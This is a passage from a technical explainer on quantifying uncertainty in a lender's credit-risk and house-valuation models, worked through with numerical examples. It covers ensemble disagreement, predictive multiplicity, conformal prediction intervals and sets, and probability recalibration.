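Suppose the lender now uses five networks whose outputs need no further calibration. For the self-employed applicant they give default probabilities of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.35. For a salaried teacher they give 0.13, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.15. Both averages are 0.14, so a record with only the average would make the two applications look the same.

The usual way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a default probability $p$ it is

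$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The result is in bits. It is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 if default and repayment are equally likely. For $M$ members with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average $\bar p$, the disagreement is

$$D=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

$H(\bar p)$ is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The sum term is the average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions. Researchers usually call that average aleatoric uncertainty and $D$ epistemic uncertainty. If all the members make the same prediction, $D$ is zero.

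| | Self-employed applicant | Salaried teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Total entropy | 0.5842 bits | 0.5842 bits |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.5242 bits | 0.5840 bits |
| Disagreement | 0.0600 bits | 0.0002 bits |

The disagreement about the self-employed applicant is roughly 250 times as large, but it is still only a tenth of the total uncertainty about her. Most of that uncertainty exists because even a borrower whose risk is known to be 14% may or may not default.

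An auditor can use the difference to judge whether a further check was worth ordering. With the same gains and losses as before ($10,000 on a repaid loan, $50,000 on a default), a 14% risk gives either loan an expected profit of $1,600. Suppose each of the five figures is equally likely to be right, and a check of the self-employed applicant's accounts would reveal which one is. If the right figure is 0.35, the loan has an expected loss of $11,000 and the lender would refuse it. Under the other four figures, the expected profit averages $4,750. The check therefore raises the lender's expected profit by $2,200, from $1,600 to 4/5 × $4,750 = $3,800. The same check on the teacher would add nothing to the expected profit, because all five of her figures fall below the 17% limit and the lender would approve her anyway.

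If the file shows that the officer approved the self-employed applicant without looking further, the auditor can reasonably ask him why, but has no such question about the teacher. The auditor still doesn't know which of the five networks was right, or whether the teacher's 14% is correct.

The $D$ of 0.0600 alone would not have been enough for this calculation, because many other sets of five probabilities give the same value, including some entirely on one side of the limit. $D$ can also be too low. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a criticism that it stays small when members give different but individually vague answers. With two possible outcomes and five members, the five probabilities are few enough to store in full.

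### When equally accurate models disagree about one person

One of the five networks would have refused the self-employed applicant. If the lender had trained only that network, she would have lost the house because of the random starting point of its training. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) defines it as equally accurate models giving meaningfully different predictions for the same individual, and argues that decisions are hard to justify on substantive grounds if they depend on which of several defensible models is used.

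Two models that each classify 90% of applicants correctly can disagree about up to 20% of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares the developer's choice between such models to a coin flip, and finds it most troubling in fields such as law and medicine, where people face a single high-stakes decision with no equivalent alternative. A mortgage applicant can often try another lender, although the delay may mean losing the house to another buyer.

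In practice the disagreement may be smaller. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calculates the lowest possible agreement among a set of models, then measures the agreement among similarly accurate models that predict reoffending. The models agreed substantially more than this worst case, even when their coefficients were quite different. This is reassuring for the average prisoner, but a complaint may come from someone about whom the models disagree.

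The paper proposes giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models predicts. If the lender did the same, rejected applicants could no longer complain that an equally good model would have approved them, but it would be expensive. An applicant with predictions of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 would count as a 15% risk and get the loan. If the average of 30% is right, the lender can expect to lose $8,000 on it. The stored 15% would also be poorly calibrated, since the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low.

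*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) studies medical models and recommends ensembles that abstain when their members disagree, leaving the case to a person. These ensembles reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. Roth and colleagues make a similar suggestion for cases where two models still differ.

Averaging reduces arbitrariness but does not remove it. The self-employed applicant's five figures vary so much that the standard error of their average is about 5 percentage points. Another five training runs could easily average more than 17%, in which case the lender would refuse her. The teacher's standard error is about 0.3 points, so her approval hardly depends on the random starts.

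Models can also agree when one of them bases its predictions on something unfair. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data, although one was influenced by gender and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. An ensemble of these two models could have a disagreement term of zero. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs evidence about the inputs the model used, and measures of spread don't provide it.

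### Members can be wrong together

If all the lender's training loans date from years of low interest rates, five networks may all estimate 14% for an applicant whose risk at today's rates is 25%. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is inaccurate. Rudner and Toner write that ensembles often give fairly good estimates, but that nobody should treat them as reliable where the user must be able to trust the system to flag its own likely failures.

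Adding more members of the same kind won't help much, because they differ only in their random starts and the order of the data. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes this objection even to methods that convert an ensemble's outputs into ranges of probabilities afterwards. One alternative is to train members under different assumptions about how future data might differ from past data. Gillis and Trappenberg report that a 2024 ensemble of this type detected unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one, but few independent tests exist. A lender could try a simpler version by training some members only on loans from years of high interest rates, if it has enough such loans.

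The spread also has no coverage guarantee. The self-employed applicant's figures run from 0.05 to 0.35, but no theorem says that such ranges contain the right probability 90% of the time, so her file cannot justifiably report "default probability 5% to 35%" as a 90% interval. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2025) calls ensemble variance a practical but heuristic measure without a rigorous probabilistic foundation. For house prices, the lender can widen the intervals until they cover enough of the sale prices it later observes. It cannot do the same for an individual's default probability, which it never observes.

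The spread can still be used more modestly, to rank cases for review. This requires only evidence from past cases that predictions were worse where the ensemble members disagreed more, not a guarantee.

### The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much recent work disputes that the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy formula neatly separate the uncertainty a lender must accept from the uncertainty it can reduce by collecting more data. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that common definitions contradict each other even in a tiny example. In it, the data leave only two possible models, one in which an applicant is certain to default and one in which she is certain to repay. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of 1 bit if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if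 it means the number of models still possible, because the data have eliminated nearly all of them.

They also report a test by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods, including deep ensembles. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the entropy formula had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so ranking a lender's applicants by either number would put them in much the same order. An auditor is unlikely to find many pairs in real files like the self-employed applicant and the teacher, who have equal total entropy but very different disagreement.

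The split also depends on the class of models the lender considers. Suppose self-employment is risky only for people in business for less than three years, and the lender uses a simple linear model that cannot combine the two facts. Five bootstrap versions trained on plenty of loans will agree closely, so the formula will classify nearly all the uncertainty as aleatoric. A more flexible model could remove part of that uncertainty using the same inputs. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) accepts that choosing a stronger class of models may count as reducing uncertainty. On that view, this part is epistemic. Others call it aleatoric, because no amount of data would remove it while the lender keeps the linear model.

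New inputs can remove aleatoric uncertainty, but they can also add epistemic uncertainty. In an example from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), a second feature separates two overlapping classes but spreads the same data over a larger space, leaving more gaps. If the lender adds bank statements to its form, the ensemble disagreement in its records may rise even as its predictions improve. An auditor comparing records from before and after the change could easily mistake the rise for a sign that the predictions had got worse.

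There is also a mathematical objection. One popular definition equates epistemic uncertainty with the disagreement term, and another equates it with whatever disappears as training data accumulate. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* concludes that no classification can always satisfy both, because some uncertainty that is not aleatoric remains however much more data of the same kind one collects. The lender therefore can't promise that the 0.0600 bits in the applicant's file will shrink as it makes more loans.

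Defenders of the split reasonably reply that a quantity can be useful even if it doesn't match its name. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the entropy-based quantities can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure, but still help in deciding which data to collect next. Gillis and Trappenberg keep the decomposition and call it a modelling convention. Kirchhof and colleagues don't want to abolish the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" either, but they ask researchers to state exactly what they mean by them and which task the number should serve.

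An audit record can easily describe the calculation, with an entry such as "Disagreement among five networks with different random starts: 0.060 bits; individual probabilities 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.35". A later reader can repeat that calculation whichever definition of uncertainty she prefers.

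## Prediction intervals and prediction sets with conformal methods

Conformal prediction provides a coverage guarantee, which an ensemble's spread does not. It measures how wrong a model was on past cases and makes the ranges for new cases wide enough to match. It works with any model, even one the lender bought from a vendor and can't inspect. But the guarantee is an average over many cases, and people often read it as a statement about the one case in the file.

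### From past errors to an interval

Suppose the lender has 99 recent house sales that it didn't use to train its valuation model. These are its calibration set. To get 90% intervals by split conformal prediction, the most common version in practice, it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on all 99 houses and calculate how far each estimate was from the sale price, in either direction.
2. Sort these absolute errors from smallest to largest.
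3. Take the 90th smallest error. Suppose it is $24,000.
4. Report every new estimate with a margin of $24,000 on either side.

A house that the model values at $300,000 gets an interval of $276,000 to $324,000.

For $n$ calibration cases and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the position in the sorted list is

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The formula contains $n+1$ because the new house counts too. With 100 sales, the 90th smallest error would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the lender would have to take the 91st. With fewer than nine sales $k$ is larger than $n$, and the method can only return an interval that contains every possible price.

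The guarantee, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state it, is that if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the description of the new house, $C(X_{n+1})$ its interval and $Y_{n+1}$ its sale price. If no two errors are equal, the probability exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most $1/(n+1)$.

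The proof treats the new house as if it had already sold and adds its error to the other 99. The model was fitted without using any of these sales, so if the 100 houses are exchangeable, their errors are too. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. The interval contains the sale price exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, which means that it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. The probability of this is 90/100, and ties can only raise it.

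The proof does not require an accurate model. An inaccurate model makes large errors on the calibration sales, so its intervals are wide. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the training data need not resemble the calibration data. The lender could therefore buy a model trained on another country's houses and calibrate it on its own sales. The intervals might be too wide to use, but they would have the stated coverage.

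The proof requires the lender to treat the calibration sales and the new house alike, and this condition is easy to break in several ways. If the lender calibrates on houses that it also used for training, the errors will be too small, because the model has already adjusted to those prices. The guarantee also fails if the lender tries two models on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smaller errors, an example that Angelopoulos and colleagues give as an exercise. That model's errors may be smaller partly because of luck with those 99 houses, so the lender should choose the model on other data before calibrating.

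Selecting cases afterwards causes a similar problem. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, criticise an earlier experiment whose designers picked the test images by hand, since such images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. An auditor who opens only the files that led to complaints has made the same kind of selection. She shouldn't expect 90% coverage among them, even if the lender did everything correctly. (A change in the housing market also breaks exchangeability, and researchers have developed separate methods for that.)

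### How far one calibration set can be off

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as over houses. The lender has only one calibration set, which it may use for thousands of valuations. If the 99 houses in that set happened to be easy to value, the $24,000 margin will be too small to cover 90% of the houses that follow.

Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how much this matters when the cases are independent draws from one population, a stricter condition than exchangeability. If $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ is a whole number and there are no ties, the long-run coverage that results from a randomly drawn calibration set follows a Beta distribution, with mean $1-\alpha$ and variance

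$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}.$$

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Range within two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3.0 points | 84% to 96% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

With 99 sales, the lender's long-run coverage has a 46% chance of being below 90% and about a 6% chance of being below 85%. With 999 sales, the chance of it being below 85% is negligible.

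An auditor therefore needs to know the size of the calibration set to interpret a disappointing result. Suppose that over tens of thousands of later sales, only 87% of the prices fall inside their intervals. If the lender calibrated on 99 cases, that is one standard deviation below the target and needs no special explanation. If it calibrated on 999, the shortfall is about three standard deviations, and the auditor has good reason to suspect that something changed or that the lender made a mistake.

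A lender that wants more protection can use a larger error from the list. Using the 94th smallest of the 99 instead of the 90th lowers the chance of long-run coverage below 90% from 46% to 6%, but it makes every interval wider.

Split conformal prediction also leaves less data for training, because the lender can't train on the sales it sets aside. Full conformal prediction, an older and more general version, uses all the data both to train the model and to set the intervals. For each price that the new house might fetch, the lender adds the house to its data at that price, retrains the model, and keeps the price if the model's error on the house is not unusually large compared with its errors on the other sales. This can make the intervals narrower, but the lender has to retrain the model for every candidate price.

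Full conformal prediction has the same average guarantee but no general guarantee for a particular dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this with a way of scoring errors contrived to make the method fail. With this score, a 90% target and plenty of data, about one dataset in ten yields intervals that almost never contain the true value. Ordinary scores may behave much better, and *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (2025) studies the question for models with many inputs. The split version is also easier to audit, because a reader who has the estimate and the $24,000 margin can recompute the interval without running anything.

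### Intervals that widen for difficult houses

A margin of $24,000 for every property is probably too wide for a standard flat in a block where ten others sold last year, and far too narrow for a converted windmill. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* that the absolute errors of such models tend to grow with the price. The models also lack information that buyers have, such as the floor plan and interior quality, which matters more for some homes than for others.

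The simplest remedy is to divide each error by the size of error one would expect for that house. Statisticians call the result a normalised or scaled score:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{|y-\hat f(x)|}{\hat\sigma(x)},$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the estimate and $\hat\sigma(x)$ the expected size of the error. The lender sorts these ratios and takes the 90th smallest as before. An ensemble can supply $\hat\sigma$. For the self-employed applicant's house, the five networks gave an estimate of $380,000 with a standard deviation of $26,000. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.6, her interval is $380,000 plus or minus $41,600. A standard flat with a standard deviation of $8,000 gets a margin of only $12,800.

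The ensemble's standard deviations don't have to be accurate for this method to work. If all of them were half as large as they should be, every ratio would double and the intervals would stay the same. They only need to be larger for houses that are harder to value. If they aren't, average coverage still holds, but the reader can learn little from the widths about which houses are harder to value.

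These intervals still extend equally far above and below the estimate, which often doesn't suit house prices. A house with hidden damp, for example, may sell for far less than the estimate but is unlikely to sell for far more. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) therefore starts from a model that estimates the two ends of the interval separately. For a 90% interval, the model estimates the price that 5% of comparable houses would sell below, $\hat q_{lo}$, and the price that 95% would sell below, $\hat q_{hi}$.

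A model learns these estimates if training penalises errors unevenly. At the 95% level, each dollar by which a price exceeds the estimate adds 0.95 to the penalty, and each dollar by which it falls short adds 0.05. The penalty is lowest when about 5% of prices exceed the estimate. The resulting interval adapts to the house, but its coverage is not guaranteed. In Romano and colleagues' experiments, such intervals from neural networks sometimes covered substantially fewer cases than they should.

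The conformal step corrects this. The score for each calibration sale is

$$E=\max\{\hat q_{lo}(x)-y,\; y-\hat q_{hi}(x)\}.$$

The score is the distance by which the price fell outside the interval, and it is negative if the price fell inside. The lender takes the 90th smallest score and moves both ends of each new interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative. If the model's raw interval for the applicant's house is $346,000 to $419,000 and the 90th smallest score is $6,000, the corrected interval is $340,000 to $425,000, which is the one in her file.

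Romano and colleagues compared three methods on simulated data that were much noisier in some places than in others. All three came close to the 90% target.

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 91.4% | 2.91 |
| Margin scaled by expected error | 91.7% | 2.86 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 91.1% | 1.99 |

Their method also tended to give narrower intervals than its competitors on eleven further datasets. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that the method typically gave narrower intervals than another combination of the same two ideas. Candès co-wrote both papers, so a lender should still compare the widths on its own sales.

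The lower end matters most to the lender because the loan officer uses it to decide whether to order a survey. The basic guarantee for a 90% interval allows all the misses to be prices below the interval. Romano and colleagues offer a stricter version that calibrates each end separately. With 99 sales, the lender takes the 95th smallest value of $\hat q_{lo}(x)-y$ for the lower end and does the corresponding calculation for the upper end. On average, at most 5% of prices will then be below the lower end.

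### Sets of labels

The same procedure works for categories such as "repay" and "default", but returns a set of labels instead of a range. The usual score is one minus the label's probability, so an improbable label has a high score. The lender calculates the score of the true outcome for each past loan in the calibration set and takes the $k$th smallest as the cut-off. A new applicant's set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

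| Probabilities of repay and default | Scores | Set with cut-off 0.60 | Set with cut-off 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.14 and 0.86 | Repay | Repay |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.55 | Repay, default | Empty |

With a cut-off of 0.60, a label qualifies if its probability is at least 0.40. Only "repay" qualifies for the self-employed applicant, while both labels qualify for another applicant whose probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.30, the probability must be at least 0.70, so neither label qualifies for the second applicant.

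The empty set means that repayment and default are close to equally likely for this applicant, but a hurried reader could think that the model found no risk or was too certain to need alternatives. A cut-off of 0.30 means that the model gave the true outcome a probability of at least 0.70 in about 90% of the calibration cases. The method allows for misses in the other 10%, and many of them will be cases where neither label reaches 0.70. An empty set is always a miss, since the borrower will either repay or default.

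The lender can add the more probable label to each empty set, which can only increase coverage, or pass the application to a loan officer. In both cases it should record that the original set was empty, because that identifies the application as difficult.

When one outcome is rare, coverage has the same weakness as accuracy. A method that gives everybody the set "repay" can reach 90% coverage and still miss every defaulter. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a remedy called label-conditional calibration, which calculates a separate cut-off for each label from past cases with that outcome.

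Suppose the lender has 99 past defaulters, and the 90th smallest score for "default" among them is 0.92. The lender then includes "default" in the set of anyone whose default probability is at least 8%. Suppose also that the cut-off for "repay", from borrowers who repaid, is 0.20, so the lender includes "repay" when the repayment probability is at least 80%. Someone with a 5% default risk gets the set "repay", someone with 25% gets "default", and the self-employed applicant with 14% gets both. On average, at least 90% of the people who go on to default will have "default" in their sets. If the lender had fewer than nine past defaulters, it would have to include "default" in every set.

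For a decision with two outcomes, a prediction set contains less information than the probability behind it. The set "repay, default" would be the same at a default probability of 9% as at 19%, although the lender's limit is about 17%. Hullman and colleagues point out that sets in general do not show how credible each member is. They cite Kiyani and colleagues (2025), who find prediction sets optimal for conservative decision makers, who want the best worst-case outcome. This lender instead compares expected gains and losses, so it needs the probability.

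Sets are more useful when there are many labels. In one of Cresswell and colleagues' tasks, a model had to recognise 20 kinds of household object in photographs from awkward angles. Its three most probable labels included the right one 95.0% of the time. Conformal sets did so 94.1% of the time with an average of only 1.68 labels, because they were short for easy pictures and longer for hard ones. A lender could use such sets for sorting uploaded documents or classifying types of property. (Cresswell and colleagues also found that the sets improved people's accuracy.)

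### What an average of 90% can hide

Suppose the lender checks 10,000 past intervals and finds that 9,000 contain the sale price. Of the 10,000 properties, 8,000 are city flats and 2,000 are rural houses.

| | Number | Price inside interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| City flats | 8,000 | 7,600 | 95% |
| Rural houses | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

Overall coverage meets the guarantee, but the price of a rural house is six times as likely to fall outside its interval as the price of a flat. The lender might approve too many large loans on rural houses without ordering a survey, and nobody would notice from the overall figure.

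Hjort and colleagues observed this kind of pattern in data on 26,362 flats sold in Oslo in 2016 and 2017. Ordinary conformal intervals were too wide in some parts of the city and too narrow in others. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives an example from drug development. A method can have the right coverage over all candidate compounds while understating the uncertainty about the most promising ones, which a company will spend money on. For the lender, the corresponding cases are loans close to 85% of the property's value, where a small error changes the decision.

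One would like a guarantee for every individual house:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\mid X_{n+1}=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for every } x.$$

No useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for inputs that practically never repeat, such as a combination of floor area, coordinates and age. If a method guarantees 90% coverage for every such description, whatever the distribution of the data, then for any given house it must return an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time. It can do no better than a method that ignores the data and returns every possible price 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%.

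The reason is that no past sale matches the new house exactly. Imagine a world identical to this one, except that houses with exactly this description always sell for $5 million. If such houses are rare enough, the calibration data will look the same in both worlds. A method whose 90% guarantee holds in every world must include $5 million in its interval for these houses at least 90% of the time in the imaginary world. Because the method receives the same data in both worlds, it must also include $5 million that often in the real one. The same argument applies to any other price.

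In practice, nobody expects a house to be worth fifteen times as much as an almost identical one next door. Methods that assume prices change smoothly with the inputs can do much better, but their coverage then depends on that assumption. Exact guarantees are also possible if the inputs take only a few values, each of which occurs often in the data. The result is closely related to the reference-class problem. The lender can guarantee coverage for groups that contain enough past cases, but not for a group consisting only of the new case, because it contains no past cases.

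### Coverage for chosen groups

A crude way to protect groups is to raise the overall target. If the lender aims for 98% coverage, 2% of all intervals miss on average. Even if all the misses fall on the same fifth of applicants, that group still has 90% coverage. This protects every group of that size, including groups nobody thought to check. But the lender has to use the 98th smallest of its 99 errors, which further widens the intervals for city flats that were already too wide.

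In group-wise calibration, the lender divides its properties into groups in advance and runs the procedure separately in each. With 99 flats and 99 rural houses, the 90th smallest error might be $15,000 for the flats and $60,000 for the houses. Each type of property has its own 90% guarantee, and the flats get narrower intervals than before. Researchers call this Mondrian conformal prediction, and label-conditional calibration is a special case of it.

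The disadvantage is that each group needs its own data. If the lender divides 999 sales into ten equal groups, each has about 100, and the standard deviation of coverage within a group goes back up to about 3 points. Any group with fewer than nine sales gets infinite intervals. The groups also can't overlap. A lender that wants guarantees for rural houses, for houses built before 1920 and for self-employed applicants would need a separate group for each combination, and some of those groups would contain almost no sales.

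Gibbs and colleagues remove the restriction on overlap. They start from the fact that coverage for every individual is equivalent to the condition

$$E\Big[f(X)\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\Big]=0$$

for every function $f$. The expression $\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}$ is 1 if the interval contains the price and 0 if it doesn't, and $f$ gives each case a weight. If $f$ is 1 for all houses, the condition means that average coverage is 90%. If $f$ is 1 for rural houses and 0 for the rest, it means that coverage among rural houses is 90%. Requiring the condition for all functions is impossible, so the user chooses a family of functions, for instance one for each group that matters, and the method satisfies the condition for all of them at once.

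For a collection of $m$ groups, which may overlap, the coverage in each group $G$ satisfies

$$1-\alpha\;\le\; P(Y\in C(X)\mid X\in G)\;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{m}{(n+1)\,P(X\in G)}.$$

With 999 calibration sales and ten groups, the last term for a group that contains a fifth of all houses is 10/(1,000 × 0.2) = 0.05, so coverage is between 90% and 95%. For a group that contains 2% of houses, the term is 0.5, which puts the upper limit above 100%. Coverage is still at least 90%, but the intervals may be much wider than necessary.

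A randomised version gives exactly 90% coverage in every group, but it is less suitable for audit records because two identical applications can receive different intervals and, as with dropout, the lender would have to store the random draw. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, an earlier method for overlapping groups could fall well short of the target coverage even with fairly large samples, but their own method did not.

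The same approach works for families richer than a list of groups, such as smooth weightings that favour one part of town or another. Exact coverage is no longer possible for the richest families, but the method can estimate how far coverage will deviate from the target. Hjort and colleagues handle geography more directly by giving nearby sales more weight when they calculate the cut-off. This made coverage more even across Oslo, though without an exact guarantee for each district.

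All these methods leave the choice of groups to the lender. If the lender calibrates for flats and rural houses, an applicant buying a houseboat has no guarantee specific to houseboats. People who belong to two protected groups also have no guarantee for that combination unless the lender includes it. An auditor should ask which groups the lender chose and whether it chose them before looking at the results.

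### Wording for the record

Hullman and colleagues find that applied papers sometimes describe split conformal prediction as "personalized" or "individualized". They compare this to the common mistake of treating 95% as the probability that a particular confidence interval contains the true value. Readers of a lender's file can just as easily make this mistake, because the file shows the interval beside one person's name.

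| Situation | Wording that the method supports | Wording that it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | "$276,000 to $324,000. The method's intervals contain the sale price in at least 90% of cases on average, if new sales resemble the 99 calibration sales." | "There is a 90% probability that this house will sell for $276,000 to $324,000." |
| Interval calibrated for a group | "Average coverage of at least 90% for rural houses, calibrated on 99 rural sales." | "Personalised 90% interval for this property." |
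| Set with one label | "Only 'repay' is within the cut-off. Target coverage 90%." | "90% certain to repay." |
| Set with both labels | "The method excluded neither outcome at the 90% level." | "Repayment and default are equally likely." |
| Empty set | "No label was within the cut-off. Referred to a loan officer." | "No risk found." |

The converted windmill shows why the statement about a single house is wrong. The fixed margin gives it the same $24,000 on either side as every other property, and anyone who knows about houses would expect its price to fall outside that range. The 90% is still correct for the method as a whole, because the intervals for flats contain the actual price more than 90% of the time.

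A wrongly worded description of a label set can contradict other figures in the same entry. The self-employed applicant's set contained only "repay" at the 90% level, but her calibrated probability of repaying is 86%. Describing her as "90% certain to repay" would understate her risk of default by 4 percentage points.

If an entry includes a 90% interval for the property value and a 90% set for the loan's outcome, the lender can claim only that both are right in at least 80% of cases on average, because each can miss in 10% of cases and the misses may fall on different applications. To claim 90% for the pair, the lender could set each target at 95%.

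## Calibrating probabilities and testing them before release

Conformal prediction adds an interval or a set of labels to a model's output but leaves its probabilities unchanged. To put "14%" in a file, the lender first has to make its model's raw scores agree with the default rates of past borrowers. It can do this, and check the result, in five steps:

1. Hold back some past loans from training, some chosen at random and some because they are the most recent.
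2. Use part of them to fit a recalibration map, a formula or table that turns each raw score into a probability.
3. Test the new probabilities on loans used for neither training nor fitting.
4. Repeat the test within groups of applicants.
5. Freeze the map and give it a version number.

### Which loans to hold back

The lender counts defaults over two years, so in October 2026 it has complete outcomes only for loans made before October 2024. It could randomly split the loans from 2018 to 2022, using 80% for training, 10% for fitting the map and 10% for a first test. It could then use loans from January 2023 to September 2024 for a second test. The first test shows whether the map works for borrowers like those in the training data, and the second shows whether it still works after the economy and the applicants have changed. If the model passes the first test but fails the second, the lender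 needs to fit the map on more recent loans.

Research on recalibration often omits the second test. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), for example, assumes that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. The distribution of mortgage data rarely stays the same over several years, and Ovadia and colleagues found that once the data have changed, recalibration on old data can be worse than none.

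Holding back loans leaves fewer for training. Cross-validation reduces this problem, and *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) uses it in its experiments on tabular data (rows and columns, like the lender's). The method divides the data into eight parts and trains eight models, each on a different set of seven parts. Each model then predicts the part it was not trained on, so the map can be fitted to predictions for every case. If the lender afterwards trains a single model on all eight parts, its scores may differ slightly from those used to fit the map, so the lender still needs separate loans for the final test.

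Neither test covers the applicants whom the lender refused, because they have no repayment history with it.

### Recalibration maps

Temperature scaling divides the model's score $z$ by a constant $T$, the temperature, before converting it to a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

The lender picks the temperature $T$ that gives the best predictions on the loans set aside for fitting. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.50, which helps if the model is overconfident. For example, a stated probability of 0.95 corresponds to a score of $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$. Dividing this score by a temperature of 2 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.81. Similarly, 0.05 becomes 0.19, while 0.50 stays the same.

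This symmetry around 50% makes temperature scaling a poor choice for the lender's model. Defaults are rare, so the lender counted each defaulter 2.7 times in training to give defaulters more influence on the model. This common practice, called class weighting, adds about 1 to every score and so overstates everyone's risk. A temperature of 2 would raise the self-employed applicant's raw 0.31 to 0.40. A temperature below 1 would lower the applicant's probability, but would also raise every probability that is already above 50%.

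Platt scaling can correct a general overstatement because it adds a constant as well as multiplying:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=-1$, the applicant's score of −0.8 becomes −1.8, and her default probability is 14%.

Isotonic regression drops the formula and assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. Suppose there are 100 loans at each of the raw scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and that 3, 9, 7 and 15 of them defaulted, respectively. The default rate falls from 9% to 7% between the second and third scores, which contradicts the assumption, so the method pools those 200 loans and assigns both scores a probability of 8%. The resulting step function can follow almost any relationship that never decreases.

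The staircase has two disadvantages. It can give the same probability to applicants who received different scores from the model, and it can produce a probability of exactly 0%. If none of the 50 lowest-scoring borrowers defaulted, the bottom step is 0%, even though a true risk of 2% would produce no defaults among 50 loans more than a third of the time.

| Map | What it can correct | When it fits | Main weakness |
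|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Probabilities that are too extreme or too cautious | Neural networks, especially with many possible labels | Cannot lower or raise everyone's risk |
| Platt scaling | The same, plus a general over- or understatement | Two outcomes and few cases for fitting | Misses more complicated errors |
| Isotonic regression | Any error that keeps applicants in the right order | Many cases for fitting | Ties, and probabilities of 0% or 100% |

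Some newer methods extend Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Beta calibration adds a third constant to Platt's two, so it can correct low and high probabilities differently. Venn–Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for each new applicant, once as if she had defaulted and once as if she had repaid. A wide gap between the two resulting probabilities is a sign that the map was fitted to few similar cases.

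More flexible calibration maps need more data. Across 104 datasets with two outcomes, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* found that maps with one, two and three constants did about equally well when there were few cases for fitting. With more cases, the map with three constants did better.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) examines class weighting on a well-known dataset of telephone customers who did or didn't cancel their contracts. Isotonic regression was the best method for four of five models built from decision trees. Platt scaling also worked well on the worst-calibrated models but slightly harmed some that were already well calibrated. Temperature scaling failed because it could not correct the two clusters of predictions that class weighting had produced. This is only one dataset, but it covers the lender's problem.

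### Measuring the result

Now suppose the lender has 1,000 test loans, and the model gave each of them one of three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 36 | 6% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 78 | 26% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 50% |

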